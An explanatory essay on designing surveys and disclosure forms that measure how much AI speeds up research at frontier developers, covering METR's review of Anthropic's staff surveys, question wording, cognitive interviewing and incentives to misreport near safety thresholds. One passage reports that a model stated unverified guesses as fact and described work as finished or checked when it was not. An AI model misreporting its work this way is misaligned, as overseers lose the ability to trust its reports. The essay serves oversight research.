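METR reasonably considered the lowest option a bigger problem than the sample size. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "Unlikely" and Anthropic would have reported 0 of 16, the same result as if they had all put it at 1%. A 40% chance is plainly not "very low", but surveying 1,600 people with the same options would not have distinguished it from a 1% chance. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

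The word "modest" matters because someone who says no, doubting that modest improvements to a company's tools would be enough, might still expect a large engineering effort to succeed. By omitting the word, Anthropic made the survey appear to rule out more than it had.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated an important field after months of public use. Without such evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion and considered some of the objections critical. The correct conclusion therefore doesn't show that the survey was reliable, since the survey could also have returned 0 of 16 for a more capable model.

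METR expected Anthropic to respond to its review by making clear that one respondent had never directly answered and by restoring the word "modest", so it prepared an updated review without those two objections. METR also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long participants had used the model. Anthropic had already disclosed that some participants were judging earlier versions of the model.

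### How the later surveys changed

For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance of having one after three months of scaffolding work. This time Anthropic published the answers without follow-up, though it suspected that discussing the question with respondents would have lowered the numbers.

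Publishing the first answers was an improvement, but it made the two surveys hard to compare. The headline result rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 (28%), although the figure for first answers fell from 31% to 28%. Almost all the apparent increase came from the change in procedure rather than a change in staff opinion. A developer that follows up on answers should therefore always publish the results from both before and after the follow-up.

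By June, Anthropic was relying on different evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model, but reports no staff survey on replacement. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. The company also considered the trend in its models' capabilities and unpublished measures of how much AI speeds up its research.

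An outsider can assess concrete failures more easily than a survey answer of "Unlikely". But Anthropic used Claude to search for mistakes and then picked striking, representative examples. The list therefore shows that the model makes errors a competent researcher would avoid, but it doesn't measure how much of a researcher's job the model can do. The card partly compensates by describing ordinary sessions whose value was close to the median. Someone at the company still had to decide that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, and a better survey could have shown how many colleagues agreed.

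### Scales that suggest an answer

Survey researchers have known for decades that answer options also give respondents information. In *Response Scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from a scale that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16% reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

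People rarely know exactly how much television they watch, so they use the answer scale to estimate. They tend to assume that the middle of the scale is typical and the ends are extreme, so those who consider themselves average choose something near the middle. The same could easily happen if an AI company's form asked researchers how many hours a week AI saves them. A scale from "less than 1" to "more than 5" would probably produce lower estimates than one from "less than 5" to "more than 25", even among people who do the same work.

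This effect may have raised the number of alarming answers to the Opus 4.6 survey. The published answers fall into three groups: unlikely, likely with improvements and already possible. A respondent with no firm opinion could have chosen "likely" as the moderate answer because it was in the middle. The table label probably worked in the opposite direction by encouraging people to think about what the model couldn't do. We can't tell from the results which influence was stronger.

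The numbers printed on a scale can change its meaning. In *Rating Scales* (1991), Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose one of the lowest six, compared with 13% when they ran from −5 to +5. People apparently understood a lowest point of 0 as an absence of success, and one of −5 as outright failure. If a regulator asks companies to rate an AI agent's independence from 0 to 10, it should keep the same numbers in later years.

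### Vague words, percentages and bands

Words such as "often" and "unlikely" let respondents avoid giving a number, but people interpret them very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

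The meaning of frequency words also depends on what they describe. *Sometimes Frequently Means Seldom*, by Pepper and Prytulak (1974), reports that people attach a lower number to "frequently" when it describes a rare event than when it describes a common one. A company where AI starts three of ten large training runs might say this happens "often", but say that AI "rarely" merges code without human approval, although this happens 500 times a month. A regulator who saw only the two words could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI starts large training runs more often than it merges code without approval.

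Anthropic's "<50%" made "Unlikely" more precise, but the band was too wide. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed almost 900,000 forecasts about world politics and found that rounding them into a few broad categories made them less accurate. But those forecasters had practised and learned how their earlier forecasts turned out. Researchers at an AI company seldom get such feedback on questions like whether a model could replace a junior colleague, so more of the detail in their percentages could be noise.

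Percentages can also hide ignorance. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that some people write 50% when they mean they have no idea (*Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*). On the Opus 4.6 question, such an answer would have fallen exactly on the line between the two outcomes. A separate "I can't judge" box would help if the company reports how many people ticked it and doesn't count them as a no.

For important probabilities, it's probably best to ask for a percentage and publish the whole spread of answers. Percentages keep detail that bands lose, and readers can still group them into bands. For people who find percentages hard, a form could offer narrow bands at the low end, such as under 1%, 1–5%, 5–20% and 20–50%. Anthropic's threshold might look very different if half the respondents chose 20–50% than if all of them chose under 1%.

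### Agreeing, ticking boxes and question order

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which is known as acquiescence. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser describe an experiment on the causes of crime. About 60% of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions. When a comparable group read the reverse statement, about 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people would evidently have agreed with both statements.

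Asking staff on a disclosure form to agree or disagree that "people make all the important decisions about training" invites the same problem. Whoever writes the form should instead ask who makes a particular decision and list the possible answers in equally neutral wording. This won't prevent deliberate misreporting, but respondents who are tired or in a hurry will no longer have a statement they can simply agree with.

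Checklists have a related weakness, because an empty box can mean either "no" or "I didn't consider this". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, sends AI companies a survey of 34 mostly multiple-choice questions. In one question, companies select every safeguard they apply to internal use of their models, with "None of the above" and "Other" at the end. One option is logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. A company that logs everything but deletes the logs after 20 days can't tick the box, and unless it explains this under "Other", its answer looks the same as that of a company that logs nothing.

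Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) found in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* that people select more items when they must answer yes or no to each one than when they tick all that apply. They also take longer, which suggests they consider the items more carefully. The form should therefore require an answer of yes, no or "not recorded" for each safeguard, and ask separately how long the company keeps its logs.

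The order of questions also affects the answers. In a 1948 American experiment, researchers asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters from abroad and let them report freely. When this question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed one about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because people had just demanded the same freedom for their own side. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller difference in the same direction.

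In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff considered which capabilities the model lacked in the same table where they judged whether it could replace a researcher, which may have brought its weaknesses to mind. If they had instead considered which parts of the job the model already did well, more of them might have thought replacement likely. In a large survey, researchers can give each question order to half the respondents and measure the difference. With 16 respondents, we would learn almost nothing from a gap between two groups of eight, so a small survey should put the main question first and keep the order the same from year to year.

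Telling respondents the purpose of a survey can influence their answers. Anthropic's staff knew that their answers could trigger stricter safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute tells companies that an expert panel will use their answers to evaluate them. METR didn't think it inappropriate for Anthropic to mention the purpose, and concealing it from staff would be hard to justify. A neutral version could say that Anthropic would use the survey, with other evidence, to assess the model. Neutral wording wouldn't remove the "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, sees in such a survey, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

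### How a cognitive interview works

Cognitive interviews can find these problems before a form goes out. For a form about AI R&D, the work has six steps.

1. The team recruits people who differ in ways that could affect their answers. It might choose a research scientist, an engineer who maintains training systems, a manager and the lawyer who will compile the form. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it included infrastructure staff in the Opus 4.6 survey and not just the heaviest users of AI.
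2. The respondent thinks aloud while answering. The interviewer first demonstrates with an unrelated question, such as how many windows there are in the respondent's home, because most people aren't used to describing their thoughts. During the answer, the interviewer says little beyond "keep talking".
3. The interviewer asks scripted probes, which are follow-up questions written in advance. Some check what a word meant to the respondent, and others ask where a number came from or how sure the respondent is. Every respondent gets the same probes, whatever they answered.
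4. The team codes the problems. Two people read each transcript separately and record whether the respondent misunderstood the question, lacked the information, made a poor estimate or couldn't find a suitable option. They then compare their notes.
5. The team revises the item and writes down which problem each change should fix.
6. New respondents test the revision, because people who saw the first version already know what the team is looking for. A change that clarifies one word can easily make another ambiguous.

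A person thinking aloud may reveal a misreading that nobody anticipated, but many respondents just announce their answer. Interviewers can use probes to check how people understand particular words, but probing can also make people doubt a question they had understood. A sensible compromise is to let people answer first and probe afterwards, while they can still remember what they were thinking.

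### How much the interviews can find

Teams often test an item on fewer than 20 people. If each interview has an independent chance p of revealing a problem, the chance of seeing it at least once in n interviews is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem that affects 30% of respondents, five interviews give an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). For one that affects 10%, the chance is 41% with five interviews, 79% with 15 and 96% with 30. These figures assume that the interviewer always recognises the problem. If interviewers notice it only half the time, the chance of finding the rarer problem in 15 interviews falls to 54%.

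In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) analysed up to 90 interviews about the same questionnaire and found that larger samples kept revealing more problems, including serious ones that small samples had missed. An item that will decide whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold therefore deserves more than the usual handful of interviews. For a less important item, five interviews, a revision and five more interviews are probably a better use of time than ten interviews about the first draft.

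Interviewers also disagree about what they have heard. In *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009), Conrad and Blair asked several people to judge the same interviews and found little agreement about whether a remark revealed a problem. Interviewers who could probe whenever they liked found more potential problems than those who could only follow up on what the respondent had said, but most judges considered many of the extra problems false alarms. The judges agreed much more about which questions most needed repair. A regulator can therefore have some confidence in a team's conclusion that an item is bad, but much less in its explanation of why.

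Expert review can supplement interviews. *Survey Pretesting* (Presser and Blair, 1994) compared several ways of testing the same questionnaire and found that expert panels identified more problems than cognitive interviews did. Expert panels are also cheaper. However, experts can't say how many respondents a problem affects, and people who know the subject well may overlook ambiguities that confuse others. It makes sense to have experts remove the obvious faults first and then interview respondents about what remains.

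The evidence that revised items measure better is encouraging but mixed. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Interviewing Techniques* (1997), Willis and Schechter used interviews to predict how changes to health questions would affect answers in real surveys, and most of their predictions held. One draft asked how much time people spent on strenuous activity each day. The interviews suggested that people were reluctant to answer "none", and many more gave that answer in the field when a yes-or-no question came first. *Does Pretesting Make a Difference?*, by Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis (2004), found that problems predicted by testing appeared in a telephone survey, but it was less clear that the revisions had fixed them.

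Opening with a yes-or-no question helped in that health survey, but the designers of the American R&D survey removed theirs because companies were using it to skip the form, so neither format is always better. Interviews can show which kind of error people are making. The team should then check the revised wording against records or answers to a second question where possible.

### The follow-ups as half a cognitive interview

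Anthropic's conversations with the five Opus 4.6 respondents resembled cognitive interviews. The company noticed answers that didn't fit together, asked people what they had meant and found that some had been thinking of a different threshold. Others changed their estimates when they considered the question more carefully. If close to a third of respondents misread a question or hadn't thought it through, its author should suspect that some of the others did too.

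But Anthropic used the conversations to change the answers and didn't reword the question. It also spoke only to people whose answers were alarming, so it didn't find out whether the eleven who said "Unlikely" had also misread the question, for instance by assuming that a drop-in replacement had to attend meetings and win colleagues' trust.

A made-up example shows the effect of interviewing only the staff who gave one of the answers. Suppose that if all 16 staff understood a question, 12 would say "unlikely" and four would say "likely". A quarter of each group misreads it and gives the opposite answer, so six say "likely" and ten say "unlikely". The company interviews only the six, and the three who had misread the question switch to "unlikely", so it reports three "likely" answers. Interviewing everyone would have given the correct figure of four, because the one person who wrongly said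 "unlikely" would also have switched.

In this example, the one-sided follow-up gives a better estimate than the first answers. But any errors it introduces are in one direction, because it can only reduce the number of alarming answers. If one of the three remaining people also backs down when a colleague from the safety team asks whether they are sure, the company reports two, half the true number. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

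Anthropic could have avoided the bias by interviewing all 16 people, which would have taken eight hours at half an hour each. In a larger survey, the company could interview everyone who gave an alarming answer and a random sample of those who didn't. It could also follow up with people whose answers were inconsistent, as long as it applied the same test to both groups. That test would not be enough by itself, because few people may fail it and a person who misreads every question in the same way will look consistent. METR (2026) found that only 3% of respondents to its survey of technical workers gave answers anomalous enough to justify removing them.

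### A worked revision

The item, answers and companies below are invented to illustrate the method. A regulator drafts this question:

> How often was AI involved in decisions about training runs last quarter? Never / Rarely / Sometimes / Often

The interviewer asks every respondent three probes after they answer:

- What did you count as a decision about a training run?
- Think of the most recent decision you had in mind. What did the AI do, and what did a person do?
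- How did you get from those decisions to the answer you chose?

An engineer at one laboratory answers "Never". An AI agent there recommends nearly every run and its settings, but a person always approves the run. The engineer took "involved in decisions" to mean that AI made the final choice. A manager at a second laboratory, which works in the same way, answers "Often", having counted any decision for which someone had used AI, even if it only drew a chart. The third probe reveals another problem, which is that the engineer considered only large runs, while the manager also counted hundreds of small experiments.

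The regulator replaces the vague word with counts:

> How many training runs did the company start from 1 April to 30 June that each used more than $1 million of computing power? Count a run once, even if it stopped and restarted. Divide the total as follows:
>
> a. No person approved the individual run before it started.
>
> b. A person approved the run, and an AI system had recommended starting it or had proposed its main settings.
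>
> c. A person approved the run, and no AI system had done either.
>
> d. The company has no record of who approved the run or what AI contributed.
>
> Approving a general budget does not count as approving an individual run. An AI system that only summarised results or drew charts has not made a recommendation.

If each laboratory started 40 such runs and AI had recommended 34 of them, both should now report 0, 34, 6 and 0. The four numbers must add up to the total, so a missing record can't be counted as a no by default. The rule about restarted runs came from a second round of interviews, in which one respondent counted one run as five because the computers had crashed four times.

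The revised item covers less than the draft. It leaves out decisions to stop a run or change its data, and a company could avoid the $1 million limit by splitting a project into smaller runs. It also counts a brilliant recommendation the same as a routine one. A regulator that cares about these gaps needs more items, each tested in the same way. The revised item's advantage is that a change from 34 of 40 to 39 of 40 would be informative, while a change from "Sometimes" to "Often" might not be.

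### Testing with very few companies

A regulator of frontier AI may have only ten companies to survey, so the people who test the form may be the ones who later fill it in. They could learn what the regulator wants to hear, or argue for wording that suits their employer. Household surveyors can avoid this by testing a question on a few dozen people, with millions of others left to ask. With only ten companies, though, the regulator could test the form at every one of them in 20 interviews, two at each.

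Former employees are good people to interview first. They know how the company really made decisions and no longer have to defend its answers, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can discuss. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left before AI agents began running experiments overnight can help test the question about code review, but not one about what those agents may do without approval.

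Smaller AI laboratories use much of the same vocabulary and software as frontier developers, and they can test a form without revealing a frontier developer's secrets. If their engineers can't tell whether translated code counts as AI-generated, engineers at larger companies probably can't either. Testing at a small laboratory won't reveal every problem, though, because one person there may approve every training run, while a large company divides the decision among a research lead, a committee and an automated scheduler.

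Even within one company, testers can find varied interpretations by interviewing different teams, because the people who train models, build products, maintain computing clusters and study safety often use the same word for different things. Testers should interview at least two people from each team, separately, so that a senior colleague's interpretation doesn't sway the others. If five people from one team misread an item in the same way, they may just share a local habit.

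Written scenarios let everyone answer from the same facts. The regulator describes a fictional company with 40 training runs, an agent that recommended 34 of them and a manager who approved each one, and asks respondents to fill in the form for it. Because the regulator knows the right answer, it can count mistakes directly, as Conrad and Schober did with their receipts for lamps and tables. Each person can also answer two versions of an item, each about a different fictional company, with the pairing of version and company varied between people. Comparing two answers from the same person requires fewer respondents than comparing two separate groups.

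Scenarios test whether people can apply a definition, but not whether they can find the facts at their own company. Some faults will appear only in real answers, as they did in the American R&D survey. In the first year of a new form, a regulator should therefore ask every company, including those whose figures look reassuring, to explain how it reached its answers.

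## Incentives to overstate or understate

A company can understand a question, keep good records and still prefer an answer that its records don't support. Frontier developers often have reasons to want both a higher figure and a lower one. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in a business that depends on its models' capabilities, while its safety policy imposed extra duties if its own research sped up greatly.

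### What each audience rewards

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered about 801 million of the company's own shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Each extra dollar on the share price would bring in about $800 million more. In Mowshowitz's reading of the original filing, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless AI starts improving AI. Evidence that AI is already doing so would therefore support the share price.

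Some companies have gone beyond exaggerating their AI use. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by falsely claiming that AI completed over 90% of its purchases. Prosecutors said the true share was effectively zero and contract workers completed the purchases by hand. Frontier developers do use AI heavily, so they are more likely to choose a flattering figure than to invent one.

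Developers also have reasons to report low figures, which keep them below safety thresholds, give regulators less reason to act and avoid alarming the public. Investors can reward low figures too, when the figures measure danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the risks of its technology in the filing and tried to sound like a normal company.

| Audience | Item | Likelier error | Reason |
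|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and recruits | Share of code that AI writes | Too high | The company sells the model that writes the code |
| Investors | Productivity gained from AI | Too high | A larger gain promises faster growth |
| Investors | Research that people no longer understand or control | Too low | A serious risk lowers the share price |
| Safety regulators | Whether acceleration has crossed a threshold | Too low | Crossing it brings duties and scrutiny |
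| Legislators considering limits on the whole industry | Pace of progress | Too high, if the company wants the limits | Faster progress makes limits look more urgent |
| Tax authorities | Spending on R&D | Too high | R&D spending often lowers the tax bill |
| The public | Research jobs that AI has replaced | Too low | A high figure causes alarm |

The fifth row applies to Anthropic. In September its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and a high estimate of acceleration strengthens the case for doing so. A regulator therefore can't assume that a safety-minded company will understate acceleration.

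These predictions are based on what each party gains, and nobody has measured the errors. Companies also publish information that hurts them. The Next Web reported that in its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low and disclosed a model it had no plans to release.

A developer can usually make a good impression without giving a false answer. It can tell customers that engineers merge eight times as much code and tell a regulator that progress has not doubled, and both statements can be true. Bias comes mainly from choosing which quantity to report, which dates to use and how to round, so a form that fixes all of these in advance leaves much less room for it.

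### What research on sensitive questions found

In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed decades of studies that compared people's answers with records, laboratory tests or answers given under other conditions. Respondents to American surveys reported only about half of their abortions. Between 30% and 70% of people who tested positive for cocaine or opiates denied having used drugs recently. In election surveys, about a fifth of people who had not voted claimed they had.

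Tourangeau and Yan concluded that such misreporting is common, partly deliberate and largely a product of the situation. People know the answer but edit it before they speak, to avoid embarrassment or to avoid trouble from someone who might find out. How much they edit depends on whether they have anything to hide and on how the survey works. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good.

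Removing the interviewer increases disclosure. Across the experiments that Tourangeau and Yan compared, reports of illegal drug use rose by a median of about 30% when people filled in a questionnaire themselves instead of answering aloud. Promises of confidentiality help less. *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined about 30 experiments and found that promises only slightly improved answers when the topic was sensitive. Elaborate promises can backfire when the topic is harmless, because they suggest that there is something to fear.

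These experiments tested individuals in households. A company fills in its form without an interviewer, but the employees who supply the answers often pass them to a manager, which may discourage candor more than an interviewer would. An engineer who would admit in an anonymous questionnaire that nobody reads the code the AI writes may not say so in an e-mail to the head of research.

### People who hide their use of AI

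Surveys already show signs that people underreport their AI use. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Yier Ling and colleagues (2025) asked university students about their own use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Some of the gap may come from students overestimating their peers' use, so the gap is an upper limit on the share who hid their own.

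*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 57% of employees said that they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. They have some reason to hide it. In the experiments in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other kinds of help.

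Academic authors conceal AI use even where journals require them to disclose it. The American Association for Cancer Research ran detection software on manuscripts submitted to its journals and found probable AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024, but fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed using AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure in 76 of them, or 0.1%. If authors had used AI in only one paper in ten, they would have disclosed about 1% of the cases.

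That last figure probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because many journals exempt grammar corrections, detection software makes mistakes, and authors may have disclosed their AI use in a cover letter. But even after generous allowances for all this, a large gap remains, even though the journals asked directly and the authors knew whether they had used AI.

Staff at a frontier developer are probably under pressure to overstate their AI use. Their colleagues built the models, and an engineer who gets little benefit from using them may look slow or out of date. A regulator who relied on these studies to raise an AI company's estimate, assuming that staff hide some of their AI use, could therefore make it less accurate. The studies support the more modest conclusion that people shade their answers towards what their workplace approves of. Staff at an AI company may be most tempted to hide that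 they don't check the AI's work.

### Hiding one person's answer among many

Survey researchers have ways to ask about such things without learning what any one person did. In randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance decides some of the answers.

Suppose a developer with 600 research staff forbids them to approve AI-written code without opening it, and a survey asks whether they broke this rule last month. Each person rolls a die that nobody else can see. They answer yes on a 1 and no on a 6, whatever the truth, and answer truthfully on any other number. If 200 people answer yes, the die should have forced about 100 of those answers, because a 1 comes up a sixth of the time. The other 100 come from the roughly 400 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 100/400 = 25% of staff broke the rule.

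No manager can tell who broke the rule, since about 75 of the 200 people who answered yes had followed it. But the estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if everyone had answered a direct question truthfully.

In a list experiment, which needs no dice, the company divides the 600 people at random into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home at least once last week", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same four and a fifth about approving unread code. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.15, the difference of 0.25 implies that 25% of the second group had approved unread code. This estimate is imprecise because people differ a lot in how many harmless statements apply to them. With a typical spread (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error is 16 points, so the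 true figure could be from 9% to 41%.

Randomised response and list experiments both work less well in practice than in theory. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders et al., 2005) examined studies that could check each person's answer against the truth. People answered falsely 38% of the time under randomised response and 42% of the time in face-to-face interviews. Some people apparently won't say yes to something they didn't do, even when the die roll requires it. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments, mostly on political subjects, and found that the bias in direct questions was usually under 10 percentage points. With 600 staff, a list experiment would add more noise than the bias it removed. Randomised response is the better choice at that size, and an anonymous questionnaire run by an outsider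 may work nearly as well and need less explanation.

Neither method can work when companies answer as companies. If ten developers rolled dice and three said yes, the estimated true number would be two, plus or minus four. The regulator would learn almost nothing about the industry and nothing about individual developers, which are usually what it needs to know about. Repeating the question would remove the protection the dice provide. A company that did what the item describes would say yes five times in six, compared with one time in six for a company that didn't, so the regulator could tell them apart within a year or two. A list experiment would have only five companies in each half, too few for a useful estimate. Randomized answers would also create a legal problem, because no officer could sign an answer as true if a die might have chosen it.

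### Just under two

The temptation to distort an answer is greatest near a threshold. The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes AI doubling its rate of progress or expects this to happen.

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in the public version, and just under 2 and possibly higher in the private one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had become a key factor in the faster trend that continued into July.

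METR read both versions and published its review on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, though Zinner says most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR therefore objected mainly that Anthropic had made a very close result sound comfortably below the threshold.

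Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising a paragraph in its securities filing. The original, of 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, added that this had already happened and warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold. Eight days later, in a second amendment, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

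In a system card dated 9 November, the day before that amendment, Anthropic reported with some uncertainty that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed only the safety documents would have read that the newest model was below the threshold and missed that the company had met it.

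Anthropic has a good reason to rely on expectation. It says in the filing that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already months old, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. METR said that Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

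Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He wrote, in a post that Brinsa quotes, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

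The published evidence doesn't establish whether a wish to stay below the threshold affected Anthropic's wording in August. Anthropic had a motive, and the public version was more reassuring than the private one. On the other hand, most of the researchers who knew the data agreed with the company's answer, and it later declared that it had met the threshold when it could have gone on saying "not yet". The immediate consequences of crossing the threshold were also fairly modest. The scaling policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of the models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review, but it doesn't require the company to stop training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Its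 chief executive said this was because safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development.

### Questions that ask only about the line

A yes-or-no question about whether a company has crossed a threshold leaves out most of what the company knows. If the threshold is an acceleration of 2, the company would give the same answer at 1.1 as at 1.97, but opposite answers at 1.97 and 2.03, which no current method could distinguish.

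A developer that answers "not crossed" may still be close to the threshold. In a made-up example with a threshold of 2, one developer estimates its acceleration at 1.4 and another at 1.95. Each treats its error as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 2% for the first developer and 43% for the second. Both can honestly answer "not crossed", and a regulator would have no warning that the second might have to change its answer next month.

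Thresholds also give companies a reason to manipulate the figures they report. China used to cut a company's income tax substantially if its R&D spending exceeded a set share of sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that companies clustered just above the threshold and that some had relabelled other expenses as research. It estimated that relabelling accounted for 24% of reported R&D. Those companies had accountants to check their figures. An AI developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could adjust its figure more easily, by changing the baseline period, leaving out an internal model or attributing more of the gain to new computing power.

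Asking for the developer's estimate removes some of this temptation. The developer should give its central figure, a range and the chance that it is past the threshold. It should report what it has observed separately from what it expects within a stated period, and name the newest internal model included. Anthropic's August answer to such a question would have been something like "just under 2, quite possibly above", matching the private report. In November, readers could then have seen that only the forecast had changed.

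A company could still skew its central estimate, and would now have three numbers to skew instead of one. But lowering that estimate from 2.1 to 1.9 gains it much less when readers can see the range. A company also has less at stake at any one threshold if its duties increase in steps. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding measures. If outside review began at 1.5 and stricter security at 2, a company at 1.97 would already be under review and have less to lose by admitting it might be at 2.

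### What staff can safely say

Many of these numbers come from employees, who have their own reasons for caution. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa reports that they voted with emoji reactions. Slack normally shows colleagues who chose each reaction, so anyone who thought the speedup was only twofold would have had to say so in front of the people who built the model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra noted that the result fits the tenfold gain in labour that a doubling of progress may require. That agreement would mean more if the votes had been secret, and repeating the poll anonymously would take an afternoon.

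Anonymity is hard to provide in a small group. In a survey of 18 people, a job title and a start date may be enough to identify someone. The company can have an outside organisation collect the answers, ask only for background the analysis needs, and publish no results for groups of fewer than about ten. Complete anonymity would prevent the follow-up interviews that reveal misunderstandings, so the outside organisation could keep the names and do the interviews itself. None of these measures removes a bias that staff share, such as the financial interest that employees who own stock have in a high figure.

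Staff also need protection when they disagree with a figure the company has published. Anthropic (2026) lists a noncompliance reporting and anti-retaliation policy alongside its scaling policy. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But the law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer who thinks the company's productivity figure is misleading may have neither that job nor a clear violation to report.

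Even people whose job is safety may not know what they are allowed to disclose. For example, a developer could dismiss a safety researcher who has been discussing its staff survey with an outside evaluator. The company might say the researcher revealed confidential information, while the researcher says the evaluator needed it for the review.

Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right without seeing the messages. A company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and a real breach can still do harm when the recipient is an evaluator. But the effect on disclosure is much the same whoever is right, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed. Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing on who may talk, which subjects need clearance and who decides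 disputes. The agreement should protect anyone who follows it in good faith, including people who contradict the company's official figure.

### Confidential reports, industry totals and publication

Developers would probably answer more fully if their answers weren't published. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the more sensitive metrics only with a select group, such as outside auditors or senior government officials. Evidence on household surveys gives some support to confidential reporting, but a promise of confidentiality only eases fears about who will read the answers. A developer near a threshold would most like to reassure the regulator, and it has the same incentive when it reports privately. Private reporting also prevents outsiders from noticing mistakes.

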